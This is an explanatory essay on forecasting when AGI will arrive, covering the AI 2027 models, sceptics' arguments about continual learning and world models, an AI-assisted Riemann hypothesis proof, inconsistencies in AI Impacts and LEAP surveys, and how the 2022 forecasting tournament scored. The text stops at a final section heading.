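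In the model, research taste matters most once coding is fully automated. AI's taste improves as effective compute grows, and an AI whose taste matches that of the best human researchers counts as a superhuman AI researcher. Whether progress then accelerates or slows down depends on whether taste improves faster than new ideas become harder to find.

| Input | Basis |
|---|---|
| Current time horizon and recent doubling time | Measurement, with wide error for the newest AIs |
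| Growth in computing power | Measurement of the past, judgment about when growth will slow |
| How much AI speeds up programmers today | Staff surveys, which forecasters then adjust |
| How much each doubling speeds up the next | Judgment, with weak support from recent data |
| Horizon an automated coder needs | Judgment |
| How much extra coders help when chips are scarce | Mostly judgment, including the opinions of researchers |
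| How fast AI's research taste improves | Judgment at first, with some measurements since |

The new model answers some of titotal's criticisms. It separates AI's help with research from the shape of the horizon curve, and anyone can change the inputs on a website and see the result. But it still lets doublings get easier over time. The thresholds that Kokotajlo and Lifland chose for the automated coder, one year and 125 years, are seven doublings apart. Those doublings would take 28 months at a constant four months each, but in the model they made a difference of only 14 months. METR's simpler model leaves out time horizons and assumes that the automated share of AI research rises smoothly with effective compute. Its date of about 2032 for nearly complete automation therefore does not depend on a guess about year-long tasks.

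### Whether the model produces the date or records it

There is some evidence that the views behind the *AI 2027* forecast came before its models. When a critic complained that the forecast lacked rigour, Lifland guessed that a more careful version would have reached similar conclusions about how plausible AGI by 2027 was. The critic thought that a forecaster not already committed to a date in that range would probably have stressed how much the result depended on two assumptions. Lifland's own final forecast for the superhuman coder was about 2030, later than the medians of about 2027 and 2028 that the first models gave with his inputs, partly because he allowed for things they left out.

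But the dates have also moved because of the modelling. The December 2025 model put full automation of coding about three years later than the April forecast had, mainly because it included a smaller AI speedup of research before that point. If the model only recorded the group's opinions, it would not have produced such a large change, especially one that made the group's famous scenario look too early. The group chose the new assumptions but had to work out what dates they implied.

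So the date mostly reflects judgment, since someone who expects a constant doubling time and sets a demanding threshold can get a date well into the 2030s or later from the same model. The model is more useful for estimating how much a date should change. If METR finds that horizons double every four months instead of seven, a forecaster who needs nine more doublings should expect them 27 months sooner. This works only if the forecaster doesn't change the inputs that rest on judgment when new measurements arrive. A forecaster who also changes the threshold can keep any date, and readers can detect this only if the old inputs are public.

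## The view that AGI needs discoveries no trend can date

Cotra, METR and the AI Futures Project all place AGI further along a curve that people can already measure. Some well-known researchers doubt that it lies on any such curve. They think today's systems lack something essential that bigger training runs won't supply, and that a forecaster who extends the trend is therefore measuring progress towards something else. They base their argument on how current systems learn, and it supports fewer conclusions about dates than people on either side often assume.

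The systems they criticise are large language models (LLMs). Developers first train an LLM to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a vast amount of text, then train it further on human ratings and on problems whose answers a program can check.

### Learning after training ends

An LLM stores its knowledge in its parameters, or weights, which developers stop adjusting before release. It may therefore repeat a mistake that a user has already corrected. Developers can't simply keep training it, because a neural network that learns something new tends to lose what it knew before. Researchers first saw this "catastrophic forgetting" in tiny networks over 35 years ago, and Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* (2026) reports that it is no easier to avoid in modern ones. People forget gradually and keep building on what they know, an ability that AI researchers call continual learning.

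In June 2025 Dwarkesh Patel called the lack of continual learning a "huge huge problem" that would take more than a few years to solve. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, later agreed. Dario Amodei of Anthropic said in August that the problem might be easier than it seems, and his colleague Sholto Douglas predicted a satisfying solution in 2026. Richard Sutton has a related objection to LLMs. He thinks an intelligent system has to learn from the results of its own actions, whereas an LLM mostly learns to imitate what people have written.

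AI agents partly get round the problem by keeping notes, which go back into the context window, the text a model can draw on while it works. *Prosaic Continual Learning* predicts that this will become quite useful over 2026 and 2027, because newer models use their notes better. Steven Byrnes, who researches AGI safety, thinks notes can't be enough. In *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn* (2026) and the discussion below it, he imagines an LLM trained on text with all trace of linear algebra removed, then given linear algebra textbooks in its context window and asked to extend the subject. He strongly predicts that it would fail.

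His reason is that an LLM produces each token by passing the text through a fixed number of layers. Byrnes thinks understanding a new field takes more successive steps than those layers allow. For example, understanding eigenvectors requires first understanding matrix multiplication, which requires knowing what a matrix is. A student's brain changes over weeks of study until the textbook makes sense, but the LLM's weights stay the same, so any notes it writes are as unintelligible to it as the textbook.

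A commenter replied that the steps can add up across tokens. The model writes down a partial insight, the next pass starts from there, and enough trial-and-error training might teach it to write explanations suited to its own early layers. The commenter admitted that current models are bad at this, and neither of them could name anyone who had run the experiment. The commenter also argued that AI research already has well-developed concepts, nearly all of them in the training data, so AI might automate AI research without learning a new field and then help find whatever is missing. Byrnes warns readers not to conclude from his post that LLMs can't reach superintelligence.

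### Data and the physical world

Yann LeCun's main complaint is that LLMs have no world model, an internal simulation of what will happen if they act. In a debate reported in The Decoder's *The case against predicting tokens to build AGI*, he argued that predicting tokens works for language because a dictionary is finite, so a model can give every possible next word a probability. Nobody can list every way a video might continue, and he said 20 years of attempts to predict video pixel by pixel had failed. 鉅亨網's *圖靈獎得主楊立昆給出AI模型的下一步！重砲批判LLM* (2026) gives one of his examples: asked whether to walk to a car wash 100 metres away, many LLMs say yes because it is so close.

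LeCun also compares LLMs with children. A large LLM trains on about 30 trillion words, which would take a person half a million years to read. A four-year-old has taken in roughly as many bytes through the eyes, about 10¹⁴, and already understands gravity. The Decoder gives a rate of 20 megabytes a second for the optic nerve, which would make the child's total about ten times larger. Since the child receives at least roughly as much data as the LLM, the comparison suggests that text is the wrong kind of data or that LLMs learn too little from it.

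LeCun left Meta in November 2025 and raised $1.03 billion to build an alternative. His systems predict a simplified description of what comes next and ignore details such as the exact pixels. Tech Times' *Yann LeCun's World Model Earns a Formal Proof* (2026) describes a theorem by LeCun and two colleagues that gives strict conditions under which such a system recovers the real variables behind its input, such as an object's position. With a simulated robot arm, recovery was nearly perfect (an R² of about 0.95) when the training data covered the arm's possible positions evenly, but never rose above 0.5 when the data came from goal-directed movement. This is a serious limitation, because people and robots usually move with a goal. When The News International's *Yann LeCun's 'world model' AI vision challenges LLM road to superintelligence* covered the launch of LeCun's company, he had given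 no date for its first world model.

### Original ideas

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen makes the broadest version of the argument in *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, a 2025 written debate with Abram Demski, who put the chance of rapidly self-improving general AI by 2029 at about 50%. Benson-Tilsen argues that a strong mind requires many algorithmic ideas, which evolution found through an enormous search that tested each design by how well it grew into a working mind. He says people have found only a few of these ideas, and he isn't impressed by those.

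He bases this on three observations about LLMs: they do badly on truly novel tasks, they need far more data than people do, and a person with the same knowledge could do much more with it. He thinks they lack the ability to arrive at ideas "originarily". A child largely works out for itself what a chair is and then attaches the word to the concept, while an LLM takes the concept from text.

Demski first argued that language models had gone from writing roughly like an elementary-school pupil (GPT-1 in 2018) to writing like a graduate student (Claude 3 Opus in 2024), so it would be an odd coincidence if progress stopped around human level. Benson-Tilsen answered that stopping there would be no coincidence, because the training data comes from people. Demski accepted that this defeated the argument as he had put it.

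Demski then pointed out that companies had already raised this limit twice. Text prediction can at best match what people write. Training on human ratings, which produced ChatGPT in 2022, can reach whatever people recognise as good. Since 2024, companies have also trained models on problems with checkable answers, which don't need a human judge. Because companies had changed methods twice in four years, he thought they could do it again.

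He also doubted that the technology inherently needs so much data. In the BabyLM Challenge, researchers train language models on about as much language as a person learns from. With some changes to the architecture and more passes through the data, the models reached the level of GPT-2, though a person still learns far more from the same number of words.

Another participant objected that even if Demski could answer every shortcoming anyone named, he should still expect others that nobody had thought of. Demski replied that researchers who fail to improve AI can try again, and that AI needs only the abilities that speed up AI research, since it can then help with the rest. This is a good reason to think the obstacles will be overcome eventually, but two changes of method are little evidence of how soon. Benson-Tilsen doesn't know how many ideas are missing either, so he is right to claim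 only that AGI within ten years isn't extremely likely.

### The AAAI survey

People who think AGI is far off often cite a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a leading scientific society in the field. For a panel report published in 2025, AAAI asked researchers how likely "scaling up current AI approaches" was to yield AGI. Of the 475 respondents, most of them academics, 76% answered "unlikely" or "very unlikely".

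That is strong evidence that the researchers who chose to answer doubted scaling alone would be enough. Their answers don't show when they expected AGI, because a researcher who thinks one idea is missing and will come next year would answer "unlikely", and so would one who thinks ten are missing and will take a century. "Current AI approaches" is also vague. Some respondents may have pictured larger versions of GPT-4, while others may have included newer training on problems whose answers can be checked.

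Several people who forecast early dates agree with the 76%. Hassabis's five-year forecast, for example, allows for one or two more breakthroughs. In March 2026 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, bet that researchers would find another architecture as big an advance as the transformer, the 2017 design behind today's LLMs. Marcus, in *Sam Altman concedes that we need major breakthroughs beyond mere scaling*, reads this as an admission that scaling won't produce AGI. But in the remark he quotes, Altman says only that a better architecture exists to be found, not that AGI requires one.

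### From a missing discovery to a date

If AGI needs new discoveries, a forecaster has to estimate how many it needs and how often they come to predict when it will arrive. Suppose the discoveries come one after another, at random but at a steady average rate, and AGI arrives with the last one. The figures below are invented to show how each estimate affects the predicted date.

| Discoveries needed | Average gap between them | 10% chance of AGI within | 50% chance within | 90% chance within |
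|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 years | 6 months | 3 years | 12 years |
| 1 | 20 years | 2 years | 14 years | 46 years |
| 3 | 5 years | 6 years | 13 years | 27 years |
| 3 | 20 years | 22 years | 53 years | 106 years |

Even if the one missing discovery is of a kind that comes every 20 years on average, it has a 10% chance of arriving within two years. Only the last row gives a confidently late date, and it assumes both many missing ideas and a slow pace of discovery. Byrnes's point about layers and LeCun's about video support neither assumption, but they do count against extending the present curve and being sure that AGI will arrive by 2030.

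Scott Alexander makes a similar argument in Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026), aimed at people who say that AGI needs a new paradigm and is therefore too far off to worry about. He asks how big the new paradigm has to be. LeCun would keep deep learning and replace LLMs, while Marcus would combine deep learning with something else. To estimate the wait, Alexander uses Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb that whatever has lasted *t* years will probably last about *t* more. In its usual form, the chance of waiting longer than *x* more years is:

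t ÷ (t + x)

The transformer is nine years old, so the rule gives an even chance of an equally large advance within nine years and a 25% chance within three. Alexander dates modern deep learning to 2010, which gives a 25% chance of an advance as large as deep learning within about five years. He adds that the field has more researchers than ever and companies already have the computing power to scale up a new method quickly. New paradigms also tend to take over where old ones stall, so he thinks the present trend may be the best forecast even if LLMs never become AGI.

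The same formula gives a 25% chance of waiting more than 27 years for the next advance as large as the transformer, and more than 48 years for the next one as large as deep learning. Alexander leaves these figures out, perhaps because he is arguing with people who already expect a long wait. The formula also estimates the wait for any advance of that size, so the next one might make models much cheaper to run but do nothing for continual learning.

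Alexander persuaded some readers of Astral Codex Ten, including one who had been relying on Byrnes's argument. Another reader disputed his claim that laboratories would turn to new paradigms only once scaling stopped working, saying that the companies were already trying every available approach. If so, they have less extra effort to put into new paradigms than he assumes. Someone else pointed out that continual learning would be little use without data efficiency. An assistant that learned 100 times more slowly than a person would have to see a task 500 to 1,000 times to learn what a person learns in five or ten.

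The falling cost of experiments supports Alexander's view. A commenter on Byrnes's *Foom and Doom 1* estimated that the computation in a human lifetime, about 3 × 10²³ FLOP, cost roughly $200,000 at the time and would cost about $30,000 five years later. At that price, small groups could test brain-like learning methods at full scale. But the commenter thought that this and similar considerations, taken alone, justified no more than about a 25% chance of AGI within ten years.

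### What the 2026 proofs test

In 2025 Demski and Benson-Tilsen agreed that LLMs did badly on new problems. When Demski asked for a proof of a new theorem, he usually got something plausible with a basic logical error, and in newer versions the error was only harder to spot. The best systems no longer do badly on new problems. AI has solved hundreds of open mathematical problems since September 2026, and on 20 November the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge published a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he worked out with Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of code that a computer can check, and two independent groups confirmed it the next day.

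The Riemann hypothesis was a good test of originality because Terence Tao, a leading mathematician, had said in advance what a proof would take. In March 2026 he was "pretty sure" it would need either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. When an OpenAI model proved a weaker version in October, the Oxford mathematician Jonathan Keating recognised many ideas in the proof that people had already toyed with. Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge* reports that his first impression of the November proof was that it was completely different.

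By his own account, quoted in Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge had the idea of combining two techniques from a simpler problem, one of them very new, and found the right setting in which to try it. He says Claude then "far outpaced" him, and he singles out one step as Claude's, a surprising choice of how long a certain chain of constructions should be. So the proof is good evidence that an LLM can have new ideas within an established field, and weaker evidence that it can choose the direction. By Benson-Tilsen's definition, any truly new idea is also originary, so he would find it hard to maintain that LLMs have no originary ideas.

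A stricter version of the claim still stands. Asimov Press' *Designing AI for Disruptive Science* argues that AI predicts well within existing frameworks but isn't set up to replace them with simpler ones. James Clerk Maxwell, for example, reduced many separate laws about electricity and magnetism to four short equations, which also implied that radio waves exist. The Riemann proof hasn't yet produced a comparable simplification. According to The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, Alpöge's attempt at a readable version ran to over 250,000 pages, and the mathematician Maksym Radziwiłł said that the proof doesn't answer the question "why?" at all. Alpöge expects other people to simplify it enormously, and it won't be clear until then whether it contains a new framework.

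The proofs provide much less evidence about continual learning, since a model can solve a hard problem without remembering it afterwards. But they are slightly relevant to Byrnes's thought experiment. Alpöge's timeline begins with a result that OpenAI announced on 6 October and ends about six weeks later. If Claude's weights didn't change in that time, a fixed model built an extremely long argument on an idea too recent to be in its training data. Still, one new idea in number theory is far less to absorb than the whole of linear algebra, and Claude had an expert guiding it. Mathematics also suits AI unusually well because a program can check every step, and few jobs provide such feedback.

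### How the sceptics have responded

The result was consistent with LeCun's position, since he had already said in the June interview that LLMs suit mathematics and code, where the reasoning happens in language. Two days after the proof, in a post quoted by NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026), he asked why a superintelligence still can't drive a car in all conditions, which most 17-year-olds learn to do in 20 hours. One person replied that a 17-year-old has had 17 years of training. That is true, but it is close to LeCun's own argument, because he thinks LLMs lack those years of watching and moving.

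LeCun's examples now are driving, household robots and cats, which all involve physical skill, so he could be right about what LLMs lack even if AGI in LEAP's sense, which leaves out physical jobs, arrives soon. He made one prediction in June that can be checked shortly, which is that by early 2027 the need for a paradigm shift will be obvious to everyone, though nobody will have the solution yet. So far, opinion seems to be moving the other way. CzechCrunch's *Atomová bomba je proti tomu domácí úkol* reports that Alexandr Wang, who runs Meta's AI laboratory, concluded from the Riemann proof that models no longer lack intelligence, only knowledge of particular fields and ways of working.

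Byrnes still holds that the brain's learning algorithm is different from LLMs and more powerful. *My AGI safety research* (Byrnes, 2026), his 4 December 2026 review of his work, repeats this claim in a part he copied from the previous year's review with minor updates. His argument about layers doesn't depend on the mathematics, but one of his supporting observations was that mathematicians had seen no useful new conceptual frames from LLMs, and that is now less secure.

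Other sceptics no longer claim that something is missing, but dispute how fast AI will improve. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, written two days after the proof, describes "responsible" sceptics who no longer predict that deep learning will hit a wall. They expect AI to improve itself more slowly and more unevenly than the people who forecast the earliest dates do.

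Patel changed his mind most. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* he still blamed missing capabilities for AI's limited use in business, and expected AGI in "the next decade or two". He changed his forecast to 2030 a week before the Riemann proof, largely because of AI's earlier results in mathematics. None of those results showed an AI learning on the job, which he had called the main obstacle. But his earlier date had depended on an estimate of how quickly obstacles are overcome, and the results are better evidence about that.

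## Whether researchers' survey answers hang together

Patel gave public reasons for changing his forecast. Most AI researchers have never published a forecast, so finding out whether they have a model of progress means asking them related questions and comparing the answers. A forecaster who reads dates off a curve will give consistent answers whether asked when AGI becomes 50% likely or how likely it is by a given year, while one who makes up a number on the spot may not. AI Impacts has included this check in its surveys since 2016.

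### Who answers

For the December 2024 round, AI Impacts emailed 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published in six leading journals and conferences the year before. Portfolio reports that 2,052 replied, about 10%, and that 1,580 remained after AI Impacts removed people it had invited by mistake. The response rate in 2023 was 15%. AI Impacts thinks the survey probably underrepresents staff at the leading AI companies, which now publish less in those journals and conferences.

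A low response rate matters most if the people who answer hold unusual views. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the organisers guarded against this by paying participants, describing the topic in the 2023 invitation only as "the future of AI progress", and looking up details of many people who hadn't replied. Researchers who took their first degree in Asia were somewhat less likely to respond, and they expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) sooner, so the forecast date might have been slightly earlier if everyone had responded.

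In 2023, only 7.6% of respondents said they had thought extensively about when AI would become smarter than people, according to Sandkühler and colleagues. The survey therefore mostly records the answers of researchers who have not studied the question.

### Asking for a year or for a probability

AI Impacts asks half of its respondents how many years it will take for a milestone to become 10%, 50% and 90% likely. It asks the other half how likely the milestone is within 10, 20 and 40 or 50 years. It also assigns people at random to a question about all tasks (HLMI) or one about all occupations (full automation of labor, or FAOL). Because chance decides who gets which wording, any large difference between the groups must come from the questions. Adamczewski gives the median raw answers from 2023:

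| Question | All tasks (HLMI) | All occupations (FAOL) |
|---|---|---|
| Years until a 10% chance | 5 | 40 |
| Years until a 50% chance | 20 | 70 |
| Years until a 90% chance | 50 | 100 |
| Chance within 10 years | 10% | 0% |
| Chance within 20 years | 30% | 2% |
| Chance within 40 years | 50% | – |
| Chance within 50 years | – | 10% |

Some researchers estimated how many years it would take for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) to become 50% likely, and their answer was 20. Others estimated the probability of HLMI within a set number of years, and they gave only 30% for 20 years and 50% for 40 years. Sandkühler and colleagues fitted curves to the answers and got a 50% chance in 17 years (about 2040) for the first group and 34 years (about 2057) for the second. The survey's headline date of 2047 falls between these dates because it combines both groups' answers.

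In the 2016 and 2022 surveys, questions that name the years also produced later dates than questions that name the probability. This may be because asking when something will be 90% likely suggests that it will become likely, while asking how likely it is within ten years invites an answer near zero. Averaging many guesses often cancels out individual errors, but it can't cancel this one, because the wording pushes everyone who gets it in the same direction.

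The effect is hard to explain if most respondents have a definite curve in mind. But it doesn't show that they know nothing, since a person can have a real sense that AGI is a few decades off without a settled way of turning that into a number. Wording also changes AI researchers' dates much less than it changes some other estimates. In a 2023 study by Karger and others, college graduates' estimates of the existential risk from AI differed almost a million-fold depending on how the question was put.

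### Tasks and occupations

The gap between forecasts for tasks and for occupations is much larger, even though occupations are made up of tasks. Researchers gave machines a 50% chance of outperforming people at every task within 40 years, while others from the same pool gave them a 10% chance of being able to do every occupation within 50 years. Curves fitted to the 2023 answers reached a 50% chance in 2047 for tasks and in 2116 for occupations. That 69-year gap had narrowed to 56 years by December 2024.

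Sandkühler and colleagues write that if the two questions refer to the same event, the gap would seem to be a framing effect, but they also point to two differences between the questions. Only the HLMI question told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. And only the people who got the FAOL question had first estimated when particular jobs would be automated, including one they expected to be among the last, a difference that Yudkowsky's commenters also noticed.

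The instruction about disruption can't explain much of the gap between the HLMI and FAOL forecasts. On the fitted curves, HLMI has an 80% chance of arriving by 2110, and FAOL has a 50% chance. For disruption alone to account for that difference, respondents would have to believe there is a 37.5% chance (1 − 0.5 ÷ 0.8) that some disaster stops AI for good. Even then, FAOL would have at least a 31% chance of arriving by 2047, but its fitted curve doesn't reach 20% until 2051.

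The earlier questions are a more likely cause. Someone who has just tried to think of the last job a machine could do is thinking of a hard case, while someone asked about "every task" may picture typical ones. Both definitions make the date depend on whatever takes longest to automate, so the people who gave later dates may have understood the question better, or they may have exaggerated the difficulty of the job they had just chosen. We can't tell which from the answers, but they show that many respondents had not worked out what "every task" implies.

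The survey also contains a crude forecast from observed progress. Researchers estimated what fraction of the progress needed to reach human level in their area had happened since they began working in it. Someone who has seen a third of that progress in ten years has twenty years to go at the same pace. The median projection was 19 years, close to the 24 years for HLMI and far below the 93 for FAOL. Most respondents also thought that progress had sped up during their careers, which would shorten the wait. But each person was describing one area, and machines won't be able to do every task until the slowest area reaches human level.

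### From three answers to a headline date

AI Impacts fits a gamma distribution to each respondent's three answers. This curve has only two adjustable numbers, so it usually can't pass through all three points. Adamczewski found one respondent who thought an event was 90% likely within 150 years, but whose fitted curve made it 99.98% likely. When he used curves that match every answer exactly, though, the overall result barely changed.

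The method of combining people's curves matters more. For each calendar year, AI Impacts averages everyone's probability that the milestone will have arrived by then. Averaging the years people give doesn't work, because a few are enormous. The mean wait for a 50% chance of FAOL was about 784,000 years, while the median was 70.

The median probability can be very different from the mean. Suppose 40 out of 100 researchers are certain that AGI will exist by 2100 and 60 are certain that it won't. The mean probability is 40% and the median is zero. If 11 of the 60 change their minds, the mean rises to 51% and the median jumps to 100%. Researchers are split somewhat like this on FAOL, with one large group giving it almost no chance by 2100 and another treating it as nearly certain.

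Adamczewski takes the median and also pools the answers about tasks and occupations:

| Analysis of the 2023 answers | 20% chance by | 50% chance by | 80% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts' method, tasks only | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| AI Impacts' method, occupations only | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Adamczewski's method, both together | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

AI Impacts' own paper gives 2116 instead of 2110 for occupations. The 2073 date therefore comes from the same survey as 2047, with no new answers. Adamczewski has very little confidence that taking the median is an improvement, and moderate confidence in pooling the two questions. He pools them partly because others have reported the HLMI date far more often than the FAOL one. That is a fair reason to include both when describing what researchers said, but 2073 is less convincing as a forecast because it is a compromise between two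 sets of answers that contradict each other.

He is surest that reports should show how much researchers disagree. In his analysis, the middle half of them gave automation by 2048 chances ranging from 1% to 60%. The raw HLMI answers allow a rough comparison between this disagreement and each person's own uncertainty. Among the middle 70% of researchers, estimates of when HLMI would become 50% likely ranged from 7 to 50 years away. The typical researcher gave HLMI a 10% chance of arriving within 5 years and a 90% chance within 50.

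Measured on a logarithmic scale, and assuming bell-shaped curves, those ranges imply standard deviations of about 0.95 between researchers and 0.90 within one researcher's forecast. Total variance is the sum of the two squares:

0.95² + 0.90² = 0.90 + 0.81

Disagreement between researchers accounts for slightly over half of the spread in forecasts, and each researcher's own uncertainty accounts for the rest. Even if we knew which researcher had the best forecast, nearly half of the uncertainty about the date would remain.

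### Whether the dates move together

If researchers learn that AI is improving faster than they thought, all their forecast dates should move earlier, and distant dates should move by more years than near ones. Between 2022 and 2023, the HLMI date moved 13 years earlier and the FAOL date 48. Each shift was about a third of the wait researchers had expected in 2022. By December 2024, the dates had moved another 5 and 18 years earlier, each about a fifth of the remaining wait. So two groups whose dates were decades apart roughly agreed on how much the outlook had changed. This suggests that the surveys track changes in opinion better than they predict when AGI will arrive.

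Predictions about particular tasks changed less than predictions about HLMI. The 2022 and 2023 surveys shared 32 questions about tasks, such as folding laundry or writing a bestselling novel. The predicted dates for these tasks moved only one year earlier on average, and 11 of the 32 moved later. Researchers expected most of the tasks within about ten years, so a shift proportional to the one for HLMI would have been two or three years.

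Between 2016 and 2023 the HLMI date moved 14 years earlier, even though the dates for 15 of the 18 tasks that AI Impacts had asked about in 2016 moved later. The task dates moved later partly because AI Impacts kept asking about tasks that AI might already have done, and respondents who thought a task was still undone could only give a date in the future. Between 2016 and 2022 the FAOL date also moved 28 years later while the HLMI date hardly changed, but those rounds were smaller, so their results were less certain.

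Researchers who built their HLMI forecasts from forecasts of particular tasks would not produce this pattern. It fits better with a change in their general impression of AI. ChatGPT came out between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, and it may have made human-level AI seem closer without changing many researchers' forecasts of when AI will be able to do laundry.

AI Impacts does not claim that its respondents have models. In its FAQ, Katja Grace, who leads the survey, agrees that trustworthy quantitative models would be better, and sees "little reason to think these forecasts are highly reliable". But governments have to act on some guess about the future, and she thinks the guesses of many fairly well-informed people are often better than the unstated guesses of whoever makes the decision.

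Existing models aren't an obviously better alternative. Sandkühler and colleagues cite a 2023 review in which the medians from explicit models ranged from 2052 to after the year 3000, while those from people's judgments, including Metaculus and individual forecasters, ranged from 2039 to 2060. The closer agreement among people could mean that they shared knowledge that was missing from the models, or that they had influenced each other.

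### The same people, asked again

AI Impacts surveys a new pool of authors in each round, so its results can't show how far individuals stick to their forecasts. LEAP, described in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), can measure this because it surveys the same people repeatedly. The paper's co-authors include Arvind Narayanan, who expects AI to change the economy slowly, and Philip Tetlock, who is known for studying the accuracy of expert forecasts.

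In summer 2025 and again in spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its LEAP panel how large AI's impact would be by 2040 on a scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver. The scale puts credit cards at level 7, electricity at 8 and agriculture at 9. The institute reports that the average expert's forecast rose from 7.86 to 8.06 over those nine months. Among all participants who answered both times, 74% stayed within one level of their first answer, 15% moved up by more than one level and 11% moved down by more than one.

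About three people moved sharply down for every four who moved sharply up, although they had all been watching the same industry. Most forecasts lay between levels 7 and 9, so one level is a big change. Some people may have had good reasons to move, and "technology of the century" is vague enough for a person to read it differently nine months later, but much of the movement probably reflects how weakly committed people were to their first answer.

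The panel's forecasts of METR's time horizon can be compared with each other more exactly. In April 2026 the longest horizon at 80% success was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year, which implies a doubling about every seven months, METR's original long-run rate. Yet the median expert did not expect 8 hours until 2030. That increase is only about one and a quarter doublings, which implies a doubling roughly every three years. At the earlier pace, AI would reach 8 hours in autumn 2027.

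A sudden slowdown at the start of 2027 would reconcile the two answers, and some panelists may have expected one. More likely, many extended the trend to answer the question about December but relied on a general feeling for the date years away. The superforecasters were more consistent. They expected 3.5 hours by the end of 2026 and 8 hours in 2028, which implies a doubling every 10 to 20 months.

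Other answers only look inconsistent. Playtech reported that in the Cybernews poll of October 2026, 66% of researchers thought that AGI already existed or would arrive within five years, while 52.4% thought it required a fundamental breakthrough. At least 18% therefore gave both answers. These are consistent if the respondent expects the breakthrough within five years, though not if they think AGI already exists.

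### A vote share reported as a probability

For LEAP's best-known early result, panelists read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress up to the end of 2030. They then predicted what percentage of the panel would, at the end of 2030, choose each description as the best match for what had happened. The question did not ask for a probability, but the institute's announcement, *Introducing LEAP*, reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid progress and a 28% chance of slow progress.

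Those figures were predicted shares of a vote, which equal probabilities only if the whole panel will agree about what happened. Suppose one panelist is certain that progress will be moderate, but expects 23% of the panel to call it rapid anyway. Another thinks there is a 23% chance that progress will be so fast that everyone calls it rapid, and a 77% chance that nobody will. Both could reasonably answer 23%, but the first thinks rapid progress won't happen at all.

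A critic raised this problem within days of the report's release in November 2025. One of the report's authors defended the design, saying that a later vote gives the institute an outcome it can use to reward accurate forecasts. Titotal, the physicist who had criticised *AI 2027*, then took up the complaint, and by early December the institute had corrected both the report and the announcement. The institute now says in both that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario. The panel's 2026 question about AGI avoids the mistake because panelists give the probability that more than half of the panel will agree AGI exists.

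The same critic objected that even the slow scenario described a lot of progress. In it, AI can do about half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and household robots can load a dishwasher with occasional help. Panelists who expected less progress had no lower option, though the instructions asked them only to pick the best match. The critic thought the scenario came close to AGI, while other people told the institute that AI had already reached that level in 2025. People who disagree this much about what AI can do now will give different dates for AGI even if they agree on how fast AI is improving.

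## Whether knowing the field has made for better forecasts

People who give inconsistent answers can still be roughly right, so the most direct test of what experts know is to score their forecasts. If working on AI teaches people something about its future, they should predict its progress better than outsiders do. Hardly anyone could check this until 2025, because few forecasts had come due. In the scores published since then, people who know the field did only modestly better than outsiders, and most still expected AI to improve more slowly than it did.

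### The tournament of 2022

Between June and October 2022, 169 superforecasters and subject experts took part in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which supplied the superforecasters' numbers that Hadshar put into Cotra's model. They also tried to persuade each other, with minimal effect, as Karger (2023) reports in *Forecasting existential risks*. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability that each group had assigned to what AI actually achieved:

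| Test | What it consists of | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | Competition problems for high school students | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU | Multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY | Questions about long passages of text | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| International Mathematical Olympiad | Gold-level score, reached in July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | – | 24.6% | 9.7% |

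The tournament ended a month before ChatGPT came out, and few people foresaw the progress that followed. In 2021 the best models solved about 7% of the MATH problems. One of the test's creators published a forecast that models would solve about half by mid-2025 and 80% by 2028, but OpenAI's o1 solved about 95% in September 2024.

On average, the experts gave the actual results two and a half times as much probability as the superforecasters did. How strongly this favours the experts depends on whether the four results are separate pieces of evidence. If they were independent, we could multiply each group's probabilities together:

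Experts: 0.214 × 0.25 × 0.435 × 0.086 ≈ 0.0020

Superforecasters: 0.093 × 0.072 × 0.201 × 0.023 ≈ 0.000031

All four results came from rapid progress in language models, so anyone who underestimated that progress was likely to miss all four. If the results count as a single event, they favour the experts by between 2.5 and 3 to 1. Treating them as independent would raise the ratio to about 65 to 1.

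Even this lead disappears in the overall scores, where experts answering questions in their own fields were almost exactly as accurate as the superforecasters. The gap between the most and least accurate groups in the tournament was only 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be due to chance. Most of the 38 questions were unrelated to language models. Many were about unlikely events, such as those involving nuclear weapons or bioweapons, and both groups scored well by giving these events low probabilities.

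The experts also did worse than the superforecasters on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024. The median superforecaster had expected $4.50, and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 10,000 tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had expected 320,000 and the experts 600,000.

The experts predicted faster progress than the superforecasters in both fields, but were more accurate only in AI. Their advantage may have come from knowing about language models, or from a general optimism about new technology that happened to be right about AI. We can't tell which from these results. People who sign up for a months-long tournament about human extinction may also be unusual among experts.

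Knowledge of any kind did help, since a sample of educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. But individual experts and superforecasters failed to beat two simple rules, predicting no change and extending the current trend. Taking the median of everybody's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation but still did not beat extending the trend. The rules did well partly because so many questions concerned rare events or slow-moving quantities, so the results don't show that either rule would have predicted AI better than the experts did.

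### One year ahead

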